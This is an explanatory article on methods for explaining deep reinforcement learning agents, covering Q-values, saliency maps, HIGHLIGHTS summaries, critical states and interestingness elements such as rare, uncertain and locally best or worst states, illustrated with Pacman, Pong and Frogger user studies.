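# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents through interesting moments and expected futures

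## How a reinforcement learning agent decides, and what an explanation over time adds

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of methods that help people understand why an agent acts as it does. The field has grown quickly, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

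A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions for what they lead to later. A move in a game may therefore make sense only in light of what happens fifty moves on, whereas a program's label for a photograph is right or wrong at once. Two families of methods explain agents' decisions over time. One picks revealing moments from an agent's history and shows them to people as short clips. The other describes what is likely to follow a particular decision, or what the agent predicts will follow. Their founding papers date from 2018 to 2024, and both families rely on a small amount of standard theory.

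### States, rewards and returns

An agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a physical machine. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. In an Atari video game, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

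Training does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n R_{t+n}$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at time step $t$, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. When γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, but when γ is 0.3, a reward three steps away keeps less than 3%.

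Because chance can affect both the environment and the agent, the same action may lead to different returns on different occasions. The Q-value of an action is the average:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,\right]$$

The Q-value is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy π from then on. The state value is the expected return when the policy also picks the present action. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the state value equals that Q-value.

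Agents don't know these exact averages, so they estimate them from experience. The literature also calls these estimates "Q-values". Q-learning, the classic way to build them, keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for that step's state and action slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the new state.

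### Deep agents: DQN and PPO

A video game has too many possible screens for a table to cover. A deep agent replaces the table with a neural network of several layers, which can produce estimates for states it has not encountered before. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known design, the Deep Q-Network (DQN). Its input is the last four frames, each shrunk to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame does not show the full situation. The network outputs one Q-value for each joystick action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. DQN then takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from a share of random moves that keep it exploring. Tested on seven games, it beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network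 trained for one game could not play another well, so each game needed its own training.

To make training easier, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. The DQN's Q-values are therefore in effect discounted counts of scoring events, so anyone interpreting them can't tell a large reward from a small one.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead trains a policy network that outputs actions, or their probabilities, directly (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). It also trains an estimate of the state value, which helps to estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse things went than the state value predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it removes the incentive to move the probabilities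 very far in a single update. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO as a method for training language models, with the same roles for the policy and the value estimate.

A DQN agent selects actions directly from its Q-values, so changing them enough changes the action. A PPO agent uses its value estimate only during training, so an engineer could discard the estimate afterwards and the agent would act exactly as before. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between estimates that a policy uses explicitly and estimates that serve only as a critic during learning. An explanation built on a critic's estimate describes the agent's prospects, but not the calculation that selected the action.

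### A correct action that earns nothing

Suppose an agent stands between a coin and a key. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Taking the key gives no immediate reward, but four steps later the agent uses it to open a chest, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the Q-value of taking the coin is 1 and that of taking the key is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. A well-trained agent therefore takes the key, even though the coin gives a larger immediate reward. With γ at 0.5, the Q-value of taking the key is only about 0.63, and the same training would produce an agent that takes the coin.

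The learned Q-values don't show why the agent prefers an action. In the table version of Q-learning, the first visit to the chest raises only the estimate for opening it. Over later attempts, the increase spreads back step by step until it reaches the key. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the "why" of a decision is lost in this process, since an important action may bring no reward itself. The agent is left with a preference and a Q-value, and different rewards at different times can produce the same Q-value. For example, a reward of 7.29 at the very next step would also give a Q-value of 6.56.

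Saliency maps, the most familiar way to explain a deep network, do not help much here. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect the network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made such maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by blurring one small region of the frame at a time and measuring how much the output changed. Regions that change the output a lot when blurred appear bright. Their agents had both a policy and a value estimate, so they drew one map for each.

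The maps can be informative. In Pong, the table-tennis game, Greydanus and colleagues first believed that their agent lured its opponent low before shooting high. The map showed that while the agent lined up the shot, its policy depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had memorised a sequence of moves that beat one predictable opponent. They also built an agent that cheated by reading an expert's recommended move from hint pixels at the top of the screen. Towers (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, recounts a test in which 31 students' trust in the cheating agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8% once they saw its maps.

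A saliency map for the agent with the key would probably highlight the key. It would also highlight the key for an agent rewarded for collecting keys, even though the two agents have different purposes. If the chest is in the next room, no map can mark it, because it isn't in the current frame. People looking at the map have to guess the agent's purpose, and they may be wrong.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested a popular example of this. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, strong agents often open a tunnel and send the ball through it, and saliency maps tend to light up around the gap. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, the bright region did not follow it, which counts against the natural reading that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. They also collected 46 claims from 11 papers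 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of behaviour, and three came with further experimental evidence. They advise treating the maps as a source of hypotheses to test. That seems right, but it still leaves open what purpose the agent's actions serve.

### One decision, a whole policy, and the road not taken

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the agent turned left just now. A global explanation describes how the agent behaves across all the situations it may meet. Saulières adds explanations of a particular sequence of actions, and notes that researchers have not agreed on a classification. Saliency maps are local explanations, and can be combined with summaries, which are global explanations made of a small set of clips meant to convey how an agent behaves overall. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition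 for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) paired summaries with a breakdown of the expected return by source, because an earlier user study had found saliency maps inadequate when paired with summaries.

Methods also differ in whether they change the agent. Some study the behaviour or outputs of a finished agent. Others modify the agent, for instance by adding new outputs to its network and retraining it. Studying a finished agent leaves it unchanged, but the explanation can use only the information that agent exposes. A modified agent can expose more, but it is a slightly different agent, so somebody has to check that it still plays as well and in the same way.

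People who ask about a decision often have an alternative in mind. Tim Miller's review of the social science of explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports that people explain an event relative to another that did not occur, in the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. A contrastive explanation answers such a question by giving the reason for one action rather than a named alternative. Miller distinguishes the foil, which is another outcome, from a counterfactual, in which the cause of an event is imagined not to have happened.

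van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turned the idea into a procedure. A user asks why the agent goes up and then right instead of right and then up. The method builds a foil policy by adding to the agent's Q-values a bonus for the actions in the question. The bonus fades with distance from the present state, so that the foil gradually returns to the agent's own habits. A model of the environment simulates both policies, and the explanation lists consequences that follow from one and not the other, such as ending up in a trap. In a pilot survey 82 people compared sample explanations. They tended to prefer those that dealt with the agent's strategy over those about a single action, though the task was a small grid in which the best next move was mostly obvious anyway.

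Contrastive explanations do not always help. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to predict an agent's next move in a maze. Some explanations showed the agent's whole policy as a decision tree, while others showed only where it departed from a simple rule that participants had memorised. Participants generally did better with the complete trees when these were the same size as the contrastive explanations or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. This shows that having to remember a rule for comparison can make an explanation less useful. However, the study excluded 36 of its 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, and it compared whole policies, so it does not settle whether contrast helps with a single choice between two actions.

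### Selecting evidence or stating an expectation

If neither the Q-value nor a map of the current frame shows what an action is for, an explanation has to use information from other points in time. The two families of methods take this information from different points, and they are based on different views of what a trained agent contains.

Sequeira and Gervasio hold that such an agent does not explicitly reason about its future when it acts; it has only learned that some actions are preferable. They therefore examine its history. Their framework counts how often the agent visited each state and where each action led, and combines these counts with the agent's value estimates. It uses these statistics to identify interestingness elements, which are kinds of situation such as rare or uncertain ones. A summary consists of clips around moments when these situations occur. Sequeira and Gervasio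 state in a footnote that the elements and summaries "are not" explanations, but that these let users interpret an agent's behaviour by watching relevant interactions.

Towers argues that an agent which estimates Q-values already computes implicit beliefs about the future, because a Q-value is by definition a sum of expected future rewards. This is slightly too strong, since the network may estimate the total without representing the individual rewards anywhere, and no one can recover them from the total, as the coin-and-key example shows. Towers and colleagues therefore change the agent so that it outputs a list of the rewards it expects at each future step, a method they call temporal reward decomposition. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) does something similar for outcomes in general. A temporal explanation explains a decision by what is likely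 or expected to follow it. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to help answer users' questions about an agent, treats explanations by expected outcome as especially valuable where rewards are delayed.

A selected clip shows something that happened, but the choice of clip can mislead. In their user study, Sequeira and Gervasio found that presenting only good or only bad moments could leave people with false expectations of an agent's performance. A stated expectation can itself be wrong. Towers gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but lost the fourth game of the match. At move 79 of that game, its internal evaluation gave it a 70% chance of winning. The figure later fell below 20%, and the program eventually resigned. Even an accurate report of the program's estimate at move 79 would have misled spectators about the game.

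### Developers and people who rely on agents

Which failure matters more depends on who is using the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separate two uses. Developers use explanations to debug an agent, either before release or after something has gone wrong. Other people work alongside an agent or oversee it, and have to decide when to rely on it and when to step in. An explanation that suits a developer may not help an end-user judge how far to trust the agent. An agent's mistaken forecast is useful to a developer, but someone about to hand over a task needs to know how well the agent actually performs and where it fails. Sequeira and Gervasio consider both groups, since they want people to delegate tasks more appropriately and to notice when an agent needs adjusting before deployment.

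Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to measure usefulness to developers directly. They would deliberately break agents, let an AI coding agent repair them using one explanation method at a time, and score each method by how well the repaired agent performs. One planned fault sets the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99 in a small grid with treasures worth 10 and 1. The faulty agent settles for small treasures nearby. Clips would show a developer that symptom, while a list of discounted expected rewards that shrinks to almost nothing after a few steps would point towards the cause. The August 2026 paper describes the design but has no results yet. Tests with people are also scarce. Of the 43 papers on explanation methods that Towers surveyed for his thesis, 14 included one.

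## State importance: choosing moments by how much the action matters

A trained agent can play for hours, and for most of that time little depends on what it does. Anyone who wants to convey its behaviour in a few short clips needs a rule for choosing them. One widely used rule picks the states in which, by the agent's own estimates, the choice of action matters most. State importance measures this as the gap between the highest and the lowest Q-value:

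$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Saulières traces the idea of state importance to work by Clouse in 1996. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credits the formula to Torrey and Taylor, who used it in 2013 for teaching between agents. A trained agent could demonstrate only a few situations to an untrained one, so Torrey and Taylor used importance to choose them. Choosing which clips to show a busy person is much the same problem.

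The table below gives Q-values for four invented states in a maze game, where a player with four possible moves has to avoid ghosts. The last two columns show variants of the measure that other researchers have used.

| Invented state | Q-values of the four moves | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus average | Highest minus second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 5.0, 4.9, 4.9, 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
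| One fatal move | 5.0, 4.9, 4.9, 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| One safe move | 5.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Trapped | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Importance is low in the open corridor because every move leads to about the same future. It is high when a ghost waits at one exit, and equally high when ghosts wait at all exits but one. When the player is trapped and about to lose, importance is as low as in the corridor because no move can change the outcome.

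### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, turned state importance into an algorithm of the same name. The user first sets a budget, since nobody can review everything an agent does. In their experiments it was five clips of 40 consecutive states each. The agent then plays 50 games, and at each step the algorithm works as follows:

1. It computes the importance of the current state.
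2. If the summary still has room, or if this state is more important than the least important one in the summary, it starts a new clip. When the summary is full, the new clip replaces the least important one.
3. It waits for ten more steps and then saves the last 40 states. The viewer therefore sees about thirty steps of lead-up and ten of aftermath.
4. It considers no further state until 50 steps have passed, which keeps the clips from overlapping.

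The waiting period prevents the algorithm from selecting a crisis that comes just after a moderately important state it has added to the summary. The crisis then appears only if it falls within the ten steps included after that state. The algorithm usually has other chances to select a similar moment during the fifty games.

A more serious problem is repetition. If the most important moments in a game are all narrow escapes from ghosts, the summary may contain five narrow escapes. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV addresses this by changing the comparison in step 2. It compares the new state with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important. A less important clip can then stay in the summary because it shows something different. The method needs a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their lists of features.

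### Can people pick the better Pacman player?

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that play Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Eating a power pellet briefly makes the ghosts edible. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents.

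In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, randomly drawn clips, and clips from the start of the agent's play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In separate comparisons, the advantage over random clips was significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. The two weakest agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, but random clips were enough to tell the weakest from the strongest. The opening clips were misleading in this last comparison, the easiest one, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on.

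A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the opening clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. In the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with the diverse summaries as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. The other two comparisons showed no significant difference between the two versions. Both versions beat random clips, with odds about 3 and 5 times as high. People's confidence didn't reliably follow their accuracy in either experiment. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

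These agents differed only in how long they had trained, so the results show that people can use the clips to rank agents by skill. They provide little evidence about whether people understand an agent's strategy.

### Critical states and the decision to take over

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, developed a similar measure for a different decision. They wanted people to judge whether to put a robot into use, and when to take control from it. A state is critical if its highest Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold $t$:

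$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}^\pi(s) > t$$

Here $\bar{Q}^\pi(s)$ is the average of the state's Q-values. The average is what the agent could expect from a random move, so the gap is how much it would expect to lose by choosing at random. In the table above, this measure gives different scores to the state with one safe move and the state with one fatal move, while state importance scores them the same. Huang and colleagues also define critical states without Q-values, as states where the policy's action probabilities have low entropy, which means that they fall almost entirely on a few actions.

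Their first study used Pong to test how people react to critical states, not how well the formula finds them. The researchers assembled each set of states by hand, with at most one error. One set was correct, while others left out a critical state, included a harmless one, or showed the paddle making the wrong move. A comparison group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. The 72 participants, about a dozen per group, then said whether they would take over in each of six situations.

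A visibly wrong move sharply reduced trust. Sets with missing or extra critical states did not significantly lower people's ratings, although people shown those sets tended to take control somewhat more often. Even after seeing the correct set, almost half took control unnecessarily in a critical situation similar to one the policy had just handled well.

The second study used critical states from two driving policies, one trained for less than a third as long as the other. They crashed about equally often, once in 640 steps and once in 700, but the weaker one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other had mastered. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, states drawn at random, or a minute of driving. Only those who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the weaker policy than from the stronger one. They also rated the weaker policy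 as less trustworthy, but that difference was not significant. This is better evidence than the Pong study that critical states help people decide when to step in, though it involves just two policies in one simulator.

### Adding saliency maps to the clips

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked whether summaries also reveal an agent's goals, and whether saliency maps make the summaries more informative. They trained three DQN agents on the Atari version of Pacman, each with a different reward: the normal score, rewards only for power pellets, or the normal score with an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught the agent.

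Each of the 133 participants saw one of four kinds of video, made of random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with or without a saliency map overlaid in green. They picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, earning points for correct choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also judged which agent played better in each of three pairs.

| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
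|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score for picking objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices of agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead of at random significantly improved the object scores, both with and without saliency maps. Without maps, it also improved people's choice of agent, which was barely better than guessing when the clips were random. The saliency maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. They may have helped people describe strategies in their own words, but the evidence was weak (a mean score of 2.13 against 1.50, p = 0.088).

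Participants rarely mentioned the saliency maps when they justified their answers. In pilot tests, some people took widely scattered highlights as a sign of a good agent that considered a lot of information, when the agent had not yet learned what to look at. The maps also moved quickly, and checks showed that they hardly depended on which action they were supposed to explain. Huber later replaced the videos with still images and paired them with counterfactual pictures, which show how the scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. In a study with 81 people, participants using the best version identified the main concern of 1.65 out of three agents on average, up from 0.8, but they were no better at choosing the right agent for a task. Pairing summaries with a breakdown of the expected reward by source also worked better than saliency maps.

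Most of the evidence for HIGHLIGHTS comes from Pacman. In a simulated highway, its clips alone did no better than random ones, which Huber attributes to the small range of behaviors possible there. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard point of comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, uses it as the baseline in a user study of written summaries.

### Where the measure goes wrong

A car on a cliff road could drive over the edge at any moment, so state importance is high for the whole journey, even though no competent driver would do it. A summary could therefore fill up with clips of the car staying on the road. Amir and Amir concede that their measure may make little sense when there are many possible actions, because agents will never consider the worst one.

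Huber and colleagues encountered this problem with a version of Pacman that has nine actions instead of four. Two of their three agents clearly avoided some of these actions. Because an agent has little experience of the actions it avoids, their Q-values can be arbitrarily low. The researchers therefore redefined importance as the highest minus the second-highest Q-value. This leaves the lowest Q-values out of the calculation, but it also gives zero importance to a state where two moves are equally good and all the others are fatal. "Left" and "up-left" do the same thing in many Atari states, so the measure could miss a narrow escape that either move would achieve.

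The average used for critical states avoids that fault, but a single disastrous action barely affects it. In the driving study, Huang and colleagues divided the steering into 200 possible actions. If one action were worth 5 less than all the rest, the gap between the best value and the average would widen by only 0.025. No definition of importance suits every environment, so *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses different definitions in different environments.

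*I Don't Think So* (2021) compares two agents by building summaries from states in which they would act differently, an idea Amir and Amir had suggested for future work. These summaries would also leave out the cliff, because two competent drivers would both stay on the road.

In some tasks, the gap is large in every state. On a tightrope, for example, any step but the right one means a fall. A fixed threshold then marks every state as critical, while HIGHLIGHTS still returns five clips, chosen by differences that may be meaningless. Huang and colleagues warn that ordinary training can produce nearly deterministic policies, which make every state look critical. They used a training method that also rewards randomness, which keeps the policy from strongly favoring one action where the choice makes little difference. This cannot help on the tightrope, where the action matters at every step.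 Showing varied states is more useful there. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does this to some extent, as does the procedure in the driving study, which sorted the most critical 10% of states into ten groups and showed one from each.

The hardest case is an agent whose Q-values are wrong. For example, a Pacman agent might never have learned that ghosts are dangerous. Its four Q-values next to a ghost might then be 5.0, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.8, the same as in the open corridor. The state's importance is only 0.2, so the summary omits the clip that would expose the flaw. Amir and Amir note that weak agents may miss states that people consider important, and propose combining the importance estimates of several agents. In their first experiment, people significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best-trained agent. They offer inaccurate Q-values in the weaker agents as one explanation.

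Huang and colleagues see the problem as useful. If a car's critical states include no red lights, an attentive passenger can conclude that the car has not learned to treat them as critical, and refuse to ride in it. This depends on people noticing that a state is missing, and in the Pong study a missing critical state had no significant effect on trust.

### Why the clips flatter the agent

A state scores highly when the agent's Q-values for good and bad actions differ widely. An agent that follows its Q-values takes the action it rates highest, so each clip centres on a moment when the agent rates some actions much higher than others and acts accordingly. If the agent is well trained, that action will usually be right. Many failures occur in states where the Q-values are close together, because the agent has no clear best action, is already trapped, or hasn't learned to recognise the danger.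 Sequeira and Gervasio therefore describe the clips selected by importance as representative of an agent's best performance. Their own framework also includes other kinds of moment, such as uncertain ones and those with the lowest value.

Amir and Amir address the worry in a footnote, where they compare their summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouts use. They admit that such videos often show only successes, but state that their own should show behaviour in states of interest "whether successful or not". The formula allows this because it measures what is at stake, regardless of how the episode ends. Some summaries did show failures in practice. In the hardest comparison of the second experiment, participants often chose the 400-game agent because the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of its rival showed Pacman being eaten. The bias is therefore only a tendency, but it is strongest for mistakes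 that the agent's own estimates give no sign of, which are the ones an overseer most needs to see.

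## Interestingness elements: rare, uncertain, good and bad moments

State importance uses only the Q-values of a single state. Interestingness elements use statistics of the agent's whole history, so they can also identify bad, rare and uncertain moments.

### A term from data mining

Sequeira and Gervasio borrowed the term "interestingness" from association rule mining, which searches large collections of records for items that occur together. Suppose 50 of a supermarket's 1,000 baskets contain bread and butter, and 40 of those also contain milk. The rule "bread and butter, therefore milk" has a support of 4%, because 40 of the 1,000 baskets contain all three items, and a confidence of 80%, because 40 of the 50 baskets with bread and butter also contain milk.

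A search like this often returns more rules than anyone can read. Analysts therefore have to prune or rank them by some measure of interestingness, as *Interestingness Measures for Association Patterns* explains. Support and confidence were the original measures, and researchers have since proposed many others. Notes from the University of Regina on a survey by Geng and Hamilton list nine criteria, including generality, peculiarity, diversity and surprisingness. The first three depend only on the data, but surprisingness also depends on what a person already knew or expected, since a pattern is surprising only if it contradicts that.

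In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019) applied the idea to agents. Their framework has three levels of analysis: the task, the agent's behaviour, and combinations of results from the first two levels. They hoped to convey an agent's strategy and preferences, justify its decisions, and identify situations where it might need human advice.

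In their 2020 paper, Sequeira and Gervasio develop the framework and select four analyses to test with people. Their examples come from Frogger, a video game in which the player moves a frog across a busy road and then from log to log across a river to reach lilypads on the far side.

### What the agent records

The four analyses need the following data:

- **Visit counts.** $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent was in state $s$, $n(s,a)$ the number of times it took action $a$ there, and $n(s,a,s')$ the number of times this led to state $s'$.
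- **Estimated transition probabilities.** $\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = n(s,a,s')/n(s,a)$ is the share of occasions on which taking $a$ in $s$ led to $s'$.
- **Q-values.** $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own estimate.
- **State values.** $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$ is the Q-value of the best action.

Q-learning produces the Q-values anyway, and a few counters supply the rest, so the framework does not change how the agent learns.

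A "state" here means what the agent can observe. The Frogger agents observed only what lay in each of the four directions: a car, a log, water, a lilypad, the edge of the screen or nothing, so the counts group together many frog positions that look the same to the agent. In 4,000 games, the best agent recorded 348 distinct observations. Counting works well when a few hundred observations recur often, but an agent that sees raw screens may rarely see the same one twice. *IxDRL* (2023) adapts the approach to deep agents.

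### Frequent and rare states

The frequency analysis identifies states whose visit count $n(s)$ is above or below a threshold, or the most and least visited states. In Frogger, Sequeira and Gervasio called a state frequent if it had at least 15,000 visits and infrequent if it had 150 or fewer. The other two counts can identify rare actions and outcomes in the same way.

Frequent states show an agent's typical behaviour. Rare states are harder to interpret, because a state can be rare for several reasons. It may be hard to reach, like a remote corner of a maze. The agent may have learned to avoid it after a very bad experience there. The state may also be new, because the environment has changed or the agent is still exploring. A developer may need to give the agent more training if the state is hard to reach, or human guidance if it is new, but doesn't need to do anything if the agent is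 right to avoid it.

Avoidance was common in Frogger. One agent had received an excessive penalty for falling into the river during training, and soon stopped jumping onto logs. It had 35 infrequent states, compared with eight for the best agent. A different agent could see cars from far away and tended to cross the road on the right, so it was rarely on a log near the left edge. The rarity of those states therefore doesn't show whether the agent could handle them.

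The visit count alone cannot separate these cases, but the time of the last visit helps. The full framework records this time and labels a state "ancient" if the agent last visited it early on, which in Frogger meant the first 40% of its history. A rare, ancient state is probably one the agent has learned to avoid, while a rare state with only recent visits is probably new. The agent with the excessive river penalty had 16 ancient states or state-action pairs, and the best agent had two.

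### Certain and uncertain choices

The second analysis measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices in a state. It estimates the probability of each action from the counts, as $\hat\pi(a \mid s) = n(s,a)/n(s)$, and then computes the normalised entropy:

$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{a} \hat\pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \hat\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible actions, and the sum leaves out actions that the agent never took. Dividing by $\ln N$ keeps the result between 0, when the agent always takes the same action, and 1, when it takes all actions equally often. Ecologists use the same measure to describe how evenly different species share a plot of land.

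Suppose an agent with four actions takes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The term for the favourite action is −0.7 × ln 0.7, or about 0.25, and the other three terms add up to −3 × 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about 0.69. Dividing the total of 0.94 by ln 4 (about 1.39) gives 0.68. The table shows this and other cases, with the labels they would receive under the thresholds Sequeira and Gervasio used in Frogger. Values of at most 0.1 count as certain, and values of at least 0.85 count as uncertain.

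| Probabilities of the four actions | Normalised entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | Uncertain |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.85 | Uncertain |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 0.79 | None |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.68 | None |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.12 | None |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Certain |

The labels do not always match the everyday meaning of the words. An agent that wavers among only two or three of the four actions does not count as uncertain. An agent can take its most frequent action more than half the time and still count as uncertain if it spreads its other choices evenly. An agent that takes one action 97% of the time narrowly misses the label "certain". The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and ranking the states by entropy would avoid the need for them.

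A high score also doesn't show why an agent spreads its choices. The agent may not have learned what to do, or several actions may be equally good, as in the open corridor of the invented maze game. Sequeira and Gervasio describe uncertain states as opportunities to ask a person for help, which makes sense when the agent hasn't learned what to do but would waste the person's time in the corridor. The visit count can help distinguish these cases, though only roughly. An even spread after a dozen visits suggests that the agent hasn't learned what to do, whereas one that persists after thousands suggests that the choice doesn't matter or that the agent can't observe the information it needs to choose.

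Neither of these analyses uses the agent's Q-values. An agent that has never learned that ghosts are dangerous may have misleading Q-values next to a ghost, but the counts still record how often it was there and what it did.

### Local minima and maxima

The transition-value analysis looks for good and bad moments. It compares the value of each state with the values of the states that have directly followed it. If $T(s)$ is the set of all these next states, then:

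$$s \text{ is a local minimum if } V(s) \le V(s') \text{ for every } s' \in T(s)$$

$$s \text{ is a local maximum if } V(s) \ge V(s') \text{ for every } s' \in T(s)$$

A local minimum is a state from which the agent estimates that things can only improve or stay the same, and a local maximum is one from which it estimates they can only get worse or stay the same. Sequeira and Gervasio interpret maxima as goals or acquired preferences, and minima as situations the agent tries to leave.

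For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the state value for the agent that chose the key over the coin rises from 6.56 at the start to 7.29, 8.1, 9 and finally 10 in front of the chest. Opening the chest ends the game, and the end has a value of 0 because no rewards follow. The state in front of the chest is therefore a local maximum. The start has the lowest value on the route to the chest, but it isn't a local minimum if the agent ever took the coin during training, because that also led to the end of the game, which has a lower value.

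State values count only future rewards, so the maximum comes just before the reward. In Frogger, the best agent's maxima were states where the frog sat on a log facing a lilypad. Its minima were states where the frog was in a bottom corner of the screen or a new frog appeared. A new frog appears after the previous one dies or reaches a lilypad, so a clip centred on a minimum can begin with a success.

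Minima include some moments that state importance misses, such as when the player is trapped in the maze. If the player has lives left, every move leads to a fresh start with a higher value, so the trapped state is a local minimum. For the agent with the excessive river penalty, the lowest minimum was being surrounded by cars. By contrast, the edge of a cliff has high state importance, but it isn't a minimum if the agent has ever fallen off, because a worse state followed.

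That last example also shows a weakness in the definition. It gives the same weight to every transition that ever occurred, so one unlucky step in 4,000 games can stop a state from counting as a minimum. The analysis also relies on the agent's value estimates, so errors in those estimates carry over into the results.

### From a bad moment to a good one

A single moment shows little about how an agent recovers from a bad situation, so the sequence analysis searches for the most likely route from one interesting state to another. In the user study, the routes started at a local minimum and ended at a local maximum, but they can also start from rare or uncertain states.

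The analysis treats the agent's history as a network, with states as points and recorded transitions as links. A route leads from $s_0$ through a series of actions and states to $s_n$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$p(s_0, a_1, s_1, \dots, a_n, s_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_{t-1})\,\hat P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Each factor combines the chance that the agent takes the action with the chance that the action leads to the next state. The December 2019 version of the paper left out the agent's action probabilities, so a route could count as likely even if the agent rarely took its actions. A revised version added them.

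Both versions print the formula with a sum where it needs a product. This appears to be a slip, since a sum of probabilities can exceed 1 and favours long routes. For example, a route of six steps with a probability of 0.5 each has a sum of 3, while a route of two steps with a probability of 0.9 each has a sum of 1.8. The short route is far more likely, because its product is 0.81 and the long route's is about 0.016.

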